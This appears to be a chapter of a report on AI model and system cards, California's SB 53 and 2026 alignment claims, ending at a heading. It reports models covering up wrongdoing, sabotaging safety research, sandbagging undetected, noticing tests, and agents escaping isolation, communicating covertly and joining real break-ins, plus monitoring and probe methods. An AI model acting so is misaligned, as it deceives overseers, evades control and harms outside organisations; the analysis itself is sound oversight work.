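Before 2026, a company that published a misleading card risked bad press and possibly a case under general consumer law. SB 53 creates specific liability by prohibiting frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless developer could still be liable.

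This gives courts a way to assess some vague claims. As the first section explained, no published result could refute the sentence "Heron does not meaningfully help novices." But suppose the developer published that sentence after privately running the trial in which Heron raised novices' success rate by 17 to 43 percentage points. A court could examine the trial and consider whether the sentence was misleading and whether the developer could reasonably have believed it. Ordinary readers still couldn't check the claim, but someone with access to the company's files could.

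The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before that, frameworks were voluntary, and a company that broke its own did not have to explain why. A company can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For up to a month, a reader could therefore be checking a new card against a framework that the company has already replaced.

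Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. An explained redaction is more useful to readers than an unmarked omission, and an investigator can later ask to see the removed text. But the rule has a large gap because the report only has to contain summaries. A developer can leave out the details of a biological test without redacting anything, and this rule then doesn't require it to explain the omission or keep the details.

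Large developers separately send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from their own use of their models, by default every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries, though an earlier version of the bill would have made them public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final votes, removing public access was one of many changes that responded to the bill's opponents. The same round of changes added the good-faith exception and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

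It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its maximum penalty in the EU would be 600 times as large. A bad card might contain several violations of the California law, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The law also protects some whistleblowers, which may matter more to the accuracy of cards than the fines do. If employees who work on the risk of serious incidents have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the Act, the developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general. The person who ran the Heron trial would know that the published sentence was misleading. She would not be protected if she worked for a contractor, because coverage of contractors was also cut from the bill.

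### Does this favour precise or vague statements?

A company's lawyer, reading all this, might well advise vagueness. Compare two commitments that Heron's developer could put in its framework:

> We will apply additional safeguards where appropriate.

> We will not release a model if expert testers get past its filter on more than 5% of dangerous requests.

If testers get past the filter on 8% of requests and the company releases Heron anyway, it has violated the second commitment but could still dispute that it violated the first. Likewise, a number in the card is easier to prove false than an adjective. The statute does little to stop a company from choosing the first kind of commitment. A framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", but the statute doesn't specify how measurable those thresholds must be.

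The law may also encourage developers to be specific. It bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so a vague description could still violate it. A developer that has to show its statement was reasonable can do so more easily with a documented trial than with a general impression, and once it has run the trial, it has little reason not to publish the figure. Precise rules in a company's framework also protect it against accusations based on someone else's interpretation of them.

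The first argument seems stronger for promises about future conduct, since a company can't know in advance whether it will want to break them. The law may make less difference for reports of tests already done, because the developer knows the results and runs little legal risk by stating them correctly.

The statute specifies what a developer has to publish and what it can be fined for, but there is little evidence yet of how developers respond, so predictions rest mostly on reasoning about incentives. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks were vague, but they did that work before the law took effect, so they were measuring a habit that companies had formed voluntarily. The fines give companies no obvious reason to change it. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance of losing a case over one precise commitment, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, far less than the cost of delaying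 a release by a day. Reputation and the cost of a lawsuit probably matter more to companies than the fines.

A researcher could estimate the law's effect by counting the commitments with a measurable condition in each framework before January 2026 and again a year later, then comparing large frontier developers with companies below the revenue threshold. The large developers' frameworks are all public. This is the difference-in-differences method used in the Hugging Face download experiment. The result would be rough because there are so few companies, but it would be better evidence than lawyers' intuitions.

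### GPT-5.3-Codex: what did the framework require?

The first public accusation under the law came about six weeks after it took effect and depended on ambiguous wording. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had failed to take the measures its framework requires for such a model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the missing measures as safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction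 with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the model's card to clarify what it meant.

So the two sides were applying different rules:

- **Midas Project:** high cyber risk → safeguards required
- **OpenAI:** high cyber risk *and* long-range autonomy → safeguards required

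Everyone agreed that the first condition was met. Under the Midas Project's rule, OpenAI broke its framework if the safeguards were absent, regardless of the model's autonomy. Whether OpenAI broke the framework under its own rule depends on a test result.

Anyone can read the framework and judge its wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He isn't a neutral reader, since Encode co-sponsored SB 53, but neither is OpenAI, which wrote the framework. The Midas Project objected that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before it releases the model. This is persuasive, because a clarification that first appears in the card for the model it exempts looks like an exception, even if the company had always understood the rule that way. The statute also leaves open when a clarification becomes a material modification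 that the company has to publish and justify as a change to the framework.

On autonomy, OpenAI said that proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts supported its conclusion, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This isn't conclusive, since topping a benchmark shows only that a model beat its rivals, but it shifts some of the burden of proof to OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) adds to that burden, because its introduction advertises the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Such tasks might still fall far short of requiring long-range autonomy. To make the claim checkable, OpenAI would have had to specify a task length, for example by saying that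 the model fails at least half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person a week.

OpenAI told Fortune, which published Nolan's article, that it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The accusation therefore remained unproven. Outsiders could always have compared OpenAI's card with its framework, but before January a mismatch would have been embarrassing rather than a possible violation of the law.

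Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### Which tests covered Gemini 3 Deep Think?

Readers also asked early on which safety evaluations covered Google's updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a form of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer before it answers. Unlike the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which was about a promise in a framework, this one is about what counts as a new model.

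California requires a new report only for a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Google could argue that a model run with more thinking time is still the same model, so the evaluations of Gemini 3 apply to it. If every change in settings required a new card, developers would publish cards so often that few people would read them.

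The opposing argument is that safety depends on what a user can get the product to do. Extra reasoning time can raise scores greatly without any change in the model's parameters, as extra attempts did on Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability. If Google ran its tests with ordinary reasoning time, the results could understate what Deep Think can do. The older results might still cover the update if Google ran the tests with Deep Think switched on and did not train the model further in between.

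The card could answer most of this in one sentence stating which version Google tested, with how much reasoning time, and whether the update involved more training. The statute's list of contents does not require that sentence. Whether the update was "substantial" under Google's own criteria is a separate question, which an outsider can answer only if those criteria are specific enough to apply to a particular change.

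### What the attorney general has done

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general and until now the only person able to enforce the Act, has sued OpenAI over a cyberattack, not over a model or system card. By the end of September 2026, he had opened a formal investigation into the July break-in at Hugging Face and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the suit on 16 November.

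The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. At that rate, he would need to prove 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation, though consumer cases can involve many violations.

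The case is still relevant to cards because much of it concerns whether OpenAI's public statements were true. The complaint alleges that the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies. SB 53 describes the same two kinds of wrong, a misleading statement about safety and a broken promise. If a court rules on how specific an assurance must be before it can mislead, developers will take that ruling into account when they write their next cards.

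An OpenAI spokesperson rejected California's account, telling the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and had engaged constructively with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state's allegations have not been tested in court.

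The attack also exposed a limit of SB 53's reporting duties. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident. Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Only the fourth could cover a break-in that injured nobody, and it applies only if the model deceived its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The legislature had narrowed some of these categories late in the process.

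According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The law would not have entitled readers of its cards to that number, because a transparency report is due when a company deploys a model, and many of the agents ran on unreleased experimental versions.

In August, OpenAI called for an amendment that would strengthen the California law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

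### Trust without routine checks

Critics of SB 53 mainly complain that it has no regular procedure for checking whether a card is true. The statute requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it does not require anyone to review transparency reports. No official has to rerun a test, look at a sample of transcripts or compare a card with the framework it refers to. The attorney general can investigate, but first needs a reason, which would normally come from an incident, a whistleblower or an outside group like the Midas Project.

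Investigating after the fact can also be slow. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated, and a court may have to decide who is right. Either way, Bonta was still arguing about access to the basic facts four months after the attack, and a routine inspection would have started earlier.

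Supporters of the law can reply that it was never meant to be the whole system. *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, argues that legislators face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. This is a fair defence of starting with disclosure, but a less convincing defence of leaving the disclosures unchecked, because later legislators will rely on them.

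The Carnegie report says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. It also argues that early choices about implementation will shape the system for years, including which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most for readers of cards, because if the state accepts a framework made up of phrases like "where appropriate", other companies will learn that they can write the same.

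The report discloses that one member of its writing group is now at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, and that an adviser is now at OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the report's findings, but the contributors finished their work on it before they moved.

Eight days later, Newsom released recommendations that would add the verification called for in "trust but verify". They came from the Government Operations Agency and a panel of four outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reproduces the central proposal that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards and that companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

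| | SB 53 | Recommendations of 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | Each large developer, in its framework | The state |
| Who checks compliance | The attorney general, case by case | Licensed independent organisations, continuously |
| What the state sees | Published documents, confidential summaries, incident reports | Also the testers' unredacted findings |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 48 hours |
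| Emergency power | None | Ordering the immediate shutdown of a model |

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the licensing and the 48-hour deadline, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports the unredacted findings. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning the testers itself, so that companies no longer pick who examines them. California has begun to prepare for this. Newsom recently signed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of AI auditors.

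State standards and outside testers would fix different problems. A tester who had examined GPT-5.3-Codex could have reported whether the disputed safeguards existed and how autonomous the model was, but not which reading of OpenAI's framework was correct. Settling that would require an unambiguous state standard. The most useful standard for readers would require developers to publish the results that would change their conclusions.

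None of these proposals is law yet. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The final version may be weaker, since SB 53 lost its audits, its higher penalty and its public reports on internal risks before it reached the governor.

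### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's law, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

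Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. SB 53 would have required audits in California from 2030, but legislators dropped that provision. Annual audits don't suit companies that release several models a year, because a card could be a year old, and its model already replaced, before an auditor looked at it. But a developer that expects someone to compare its records with its published claims has a reason to get the claims right the first time. How much the audits find will depend on what the auditors have to compare. If they only check whether a company followed its framework, companies with vaguer frameworks will pass more easily.

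## 2026: alignment claims and outside review

In their 2026 cards, Anthropic and OpenAI also claimed that their new models were well aligned. A model is aligned to the extent that it acts as its developer and users intend, even when it could finish a task faster by ignoring their intentions. Alignment matters more as companies give models access to real computers and let them work for hours with little supervision.

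It is harder to check that a model is aligned than that it lacks a skill. To test a skill, evaluators can tell the model to do its best and give it good tools and many attempts. If it still fails, it probably can't do the task, unless it is failing on purpose. Alignment concerns what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, in every situation users will put it in. The overall rate of misbehaviour depends on how often the model misbehaves in each type of situation and how common that situation is. Before release, developers can measure the first and estimate the second, but only for situations they have thought of.

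Some misbehaviour is also too rare for tests to find. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, monitoring caught early versions of the model clearly covering up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. A tester would need about three million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a million. Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts for its targeted tests. Testers can make misbehaviour more likely by tempting the model, but the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

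### Best aligned and most dangerous

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card in April 2026, when it gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Both can be true. If a new model acts recklessly half as often per task as the old one, but people give it five times as many unsupervised tasks, it will commit 2.5 times as many reckless acts, and a more capable model can do more damage with each.

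Much of the evidence that Mythos Preview is "best aligned" comes from comparisons with older Anthropic models. In one simulated test, it took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier model. In Anthropic's adversarial tests, attempts to misuse it succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

An outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, found no case in which Mythos Preview undermined AI safety research unprompted. The partner then placed models in sessions where such sabotage had already begun. An early version of Mythos Preview continued it in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output didn't match its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The partner noted that models might never encounter such a situation in real use. Even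 so, these results make "best aligned on essentially every dimension" a generous summary.

Most outsiders can't rerun any of these tests. One of the test suites Anthropic used is open source, but the public has no access to Mythos Preview.

The card also gives some evidence of how well alignment testing works. Before letting staff use the first version as a coding agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours examining its alignment, a step it had not taken with earlier models. A team ran about a dozen sets of tests, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and recommended going ahead. In the following weeks, early versions got round restrictions, leaked internal technical material and, in a few cases, tried to hide what they had done. The review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which was found only when staff used the model under monitoring.

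Anthropic gives several reasons for this. The behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long sessions, which its automated tester did not imitate well. Only a small group had access during the review, so they tried the model on fewer kinds of work, and the short deadline led people to look for blatant failures. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but its disclosures are also a reason to doubt other reassuring results from short tests. The company has since added tests aimed at these problems and reports no comparably severe incidents with the final version, although that version had been in use for less time.

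Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that Anthropic had trained away warning signs "superficially". *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him and another critic, who thought Anthropic could truthfully have claimed only high scores on its own alignment benchmarks. Soares's worry is reasonable, because Anthropic did adjust the training with the incidents in mind, and the model might have learned to behave well only in situations similar to those where it had been corrected. Anthropic partly answers this by saying that, apart from its review of behaviour during training, none of its assessments used the same prompts, tools or detailed scenarios as the training. This makes it less likely that the model had simply learned the tests, but it doesn't rule out Soares's explanation, because different scenarios can still have a lot in common.

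Anthropic made a more modest claim for its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026 and which share the same underlying model. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour in an automated assessment as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". The comparison can be wrong, so it tells readers more than "low" alone. But to interpret it, they need to know how well aligned Opus 4.8 was. The frog-boiling effect that Anthropic described for its biology tests could also occur here.

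### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will look better aligned than it is.

Anthropic used interpretability methods, which try to read what a model is processing from its internal activity, to check whether Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, it found evidence that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic judged that this rate was low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual cases. It acknowledged that the method was new and that it had no figures for earlier models.

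Whether a 29% rate of suspicion is low enough depends on which tests make the model suspicious. Suppose 300 of 1,000 tests offer the model a real temptation. If suspicion is spread evenly, the model suspects nothing in 71% of those 300, which leaves 213 informative tests. If all 290 suspicious cases are among the 300, only ten are left. That pattern is extreme, but something like it is plausible because a scene designed to tempt a model may well look artificial.

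Anthropic can partly check whether a model is behaving well because it suspects a test. It can suppress the internal signals associated with that suspicion, rerun the test and see whether the model behaves worse. It included a version of this check in the 24-hour review. Outsiders can do the same only with access to the model's internals.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures awareness differently, by searching the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks in a simulation, Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of cases and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

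Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. Astra wrote about being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. One setting lower, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. OpenAI published this conclusion in its card, although it is in tension with the claim that Astra is better aligned.

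These figures count only suspicion that the model puts into words. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that Astra puts less into words than its predecessor, so the real rate of suspicion may be higher.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which it could also attack targets outside the task. The whole environment was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. The institute was still investigating this. It also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing something out of bounds, so a model that acts on the belief that it is in a test can be dangerous if it is mistaken.

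### The numbers behind "better aligned"

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the Astra card in September, says Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The card includes many comparisons to support this claim.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
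| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work, with the usual instructions to ask first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance. The coding result is the least certain because it depends on only 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks. If the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reported 53% reduction is about 30% to 69%. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI's examples of flagged behavior include using a service's credentials without permission and weakening a safeguard on software releases.

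The coding result has a second problem, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. The same card reports that Astra writes shorter chains of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating in them. Some of the fall in flagged misbehaviour could therefore be because Astra reveals less. That can't explain the results on the hacking exercises or the message board, where OpenAI could see whether the model had carried out the forbidden act.

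OpenAI changed the alignment section six days after release to explain that observing no failures in a test doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere, and that readers should consider the results together with evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI built several tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model is less likely to have learned them. The safety overview, dated 3 September, makes the same claim about alignment without mentioning these limits.

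OpenAI has also called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Transformer. The alignment results in the safety overview compare Astra only with Sol, so they can't show that it is better aligned than other companies' models.

One outside result points the other way. In the UK institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra went after out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The card gives no figure for Sol on this test, but The Next Web later reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Astra's rate is higher there than in the card, so the two sets of runs probably differed.

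The newer model did more than four times worse on that test, so it isn't better aligned in every respect, though it could still be better aligned overall. The measure also mixes willingness with skill, because Sol may have started attacks it couldn't finish. To separate the two, a reader would need the number of attempted attacks as well as completed ones.

OpenAI is most candid about monitoring. It reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and, when told to, can deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend, as quoted by Transformer. OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. But it doesn't state the limit, so nobody outside the company will be able to tell when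 a model has crossed it.

### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu think that even much better behavioural tests couldn't rule out a hidden objective. They call the wider problem the audit gap, meaning the difference between the access that a law's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent verifiers can get. They judge that secure access to confidential material could help verifiers partly close the gap for the EU's rules on systemic-risk models. For California's SB 53, they think the necessary access isn't available at scale. They acknowledge that both judgements depend on what one thinks a verifier should be able to obtain.

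They want evaluators to add evidence from inside the model. The simplest kind comes from a linear probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a property, such as deception, from the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

This is impressive, but it would not settle whether a model is deceptive in ordinary use. Suppose that 100 of a million responses are deceptive and a probe catches 97 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 1% of the honest responses, or roughly 10,000, so only about 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. The probe would be useful for choosing transcripts for people to read, but it would be a poor way to prove that a model never deceives.

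Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a narrow claim, for instance that the model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that recognises the relevant requests;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to see which ones the refusals depend on;
- a comparison showing that the mechanism emerged during safety training.

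An independent verifier would rerun all three in a sealed computing environment, compare the results with minimum scores set in advance, and publish the outcome even if it was unfavourable. Parts of this are not yet practical for the largest models.

They think the strongest objection is that internal evidence may turn out to be just as fragile, because a probe can give the same answer every time without measuring what matters for safety. They reply that agreement between different methods is better evidence than any single method. They also list what would change their minds, which few developers do for their own claims. One example is evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release without internal evidence.

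The cards offer some support for combining methods. The evidence of Mythos Preview's unspoken suspicion came from its internals and would not have appeared in its words alone. Monitoring of staff use caught the behaviour that the 24-hour review had missed. Anthropic relies on this range of evidence, including a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, when it says it found no significant sign of coherent misaligned goals.

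Combining the methods adds more when they fail for different reasons. If each of three methods has a 30% chance of missing a hidden problem, and the misses are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the misses share a cause, such as the model behaving badly only in circumstances that never arose, the chance stays near 30%. Anthropic warns that, without further progress, its present methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

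### What the July incidents tested

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published reassuring statements about their models, and the break-ins that came to light in July 2026 provide a way to check those statements.

The Mythos Preview card claimed that the final model had shown no misbehaviour as severe as that of the early versions. The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed did not test this claim, because the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The card's warnings have held up better than this claim, since it had already described models getting round network restrictions in about 0.01% of training episodes.

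Anthropic's claim for Mythos 5 is harder to judge, because the model took part in a real breach. The claim was that its misbehaviour was low in an automated assessment, and an event outside the assessment can't change that result. Anthropic also gave no numerical limit for "low" that breaches could exceed. The claim was therefore also untested, although the inference from a low score to safe behaviour now looks weaker. The tests that led to the breaches were misconfigured, which suggests that the company's arrangements failed as well as the model. The earliest of them was from April, two months before the card.

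Earlier cards had probably made no claim about the kind of behaviour seen in the OpenAI case, and even an honest card could not have warned about it if nobody had measured it. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that some 700 of them joined the attack. The Astra card describes OpenAI's tests for unintended communication between agents as still in development and based partly on what the company learned from the incident.

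The escape of hundreds of agents seems to contradict OpenAI's public assurance of constant oversight, if California's complaint describes that assurance fairly. The assurance was not in a model card or system card.

The Astra card came out after the July attack and compares Astra with the previous generation of models, so the attack can't contradict it. In response to the attack, OpenAI added hacking exercises with off-limits systems, and Sol attacked those systems in more than half of the hardest cases. OpenAI might have had a warning before July if it had run a version of this test earlier, though such a test is easier to design once the failure is known.

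The incident also changed how OpenAI handled models before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes pausing some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. The Astra card's section on internal deployment lists encryption of saved versions, human staff who can stop a task, and alignment tests that a model must pass before wider use inside the company. This is useful because the breaches happened during testing, which a card about a finished product can easily leave out, but outsiders can't check that any of these controls work.

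### Risk reports

Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, which cover the overall risk from its models. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, its policy requires it to explain how that model changes the analysis. For Mythos Preview, it published a separate report on alignment, and the card summarises the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

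This format suits alignment better than a list of scores. Anthropic can argue that a model is unlikely to cause a disaster even if it is imperfectly aligned, because it lacks certain abilities or monitoring would catch it. A critic can then challenge a particular step in the argument. But the wording is vague. Anthropic set out to examine whether the model poses a "significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later significantly harmful outcomes". It didn't put a number on any of the three uses of "significant", so two reviewers could agree about every fact and still disagree about the answer.

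Another report followed in August 2026. The online review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* treats it as highly relevant background to the card for those models. Readers who want the whole argument about a model therefore have to follow at least two series of documents.

An outside review of a risk report can add a good deal if the reviewer sees the evidence that the company removed from the public version. Readers then need to know what the reviewer saw, who chose the reviewer and who paid. The same applies to outside tests that a company reports in a card, where the limits on access can be severe:

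- Apollo had three days with Astra, and could read its chain of thought for two of them. It could not read Sol's at all, which is why it compared Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5.
- Andon Labs, which runs simulated businesses to see how models compete, had only an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It found that version substantially more aggressive than its predecessors. Anthropic expected the final version to do somewhat better and said it regretted not having provided it.

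Both companies disclosed these limits, so readers can take them into account.

### What evaluators leave out about themselves

This kind of disclosure has not been the norm. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside organisations published between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered each of nine aspects of its context.

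| Aspect | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Only seven reports included any information about access, and none covered it fully. Only three, all by developers, included any information about selection and payment. All seven of the sample's reports by METR, the UK institute and Apollo scored zero on selection and payment.

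Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so an evaluator could have earned full marks by explaining that nobody had reviewed its work. The scores therefore don't show that the evaluators were biased or the tests poor. But the omission matters when a company uses an outside evaluator's name to make its own conclusion more credible. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract, or for early access to the next model, has a reason to be lenient, and readers can't judge how strong that reason is unless they know the terms of the arrangement.

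Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card" that would report these details, as a separate document or a section of an existing card. It would also state when the findings go out of date, for instance after further training. Preparing the card would take evaluators little effort.

### A review by readers

A reviewer that needs nothing from the developer is free of these pressures but can see much less. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card from the outside by comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. It did not test the models. Testing was hardly possible when it published its findings, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide after a US export-control order.

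Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing software or on settings that the public can't use, and others require very large amounts of computing power. The analysis finds similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but judges that Anthropic gave more information than either about how its models compared with competitors' and whether its models' training data included test questions.

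The review's most serious criticism concerns alignment. In a test by the UK institute, which Anthropic reports in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The reviewers call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presents the model as better than the evidence shows, because the card reports the result without emphasis under a reassuring headline.

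The criticism is fair but incomplete. Anthropic summarises Mythos 5's behaviour in the card as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8, and a reader who saw only that summary would not expect a sevenfold increase on any measure. An overall comparison can be accurate and still hide a large change in one area. But Simula's summary gives the ratio without the underlying rates. A sevenfold increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, and these would call for very different responses.

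Simula also reports that Mythos 5 is less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The evidence is mixed, and different tests can lead to opposite conclusions. Anthropic writes that the model scored between two of its predecessors on coding and computer-use safety tests, and achieved the best result yet on one outside benchmark of prompt injection.

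Anthropic had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user, which makes the card harder for outsiders to check. Someone who tried to repeat a capability test through the public product might get a lower score and wrongly conclude that the card was false. A tester who doesn't know about the safeguard could also underestimate how dangerous the model is.

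### Auditing the company as well as the model

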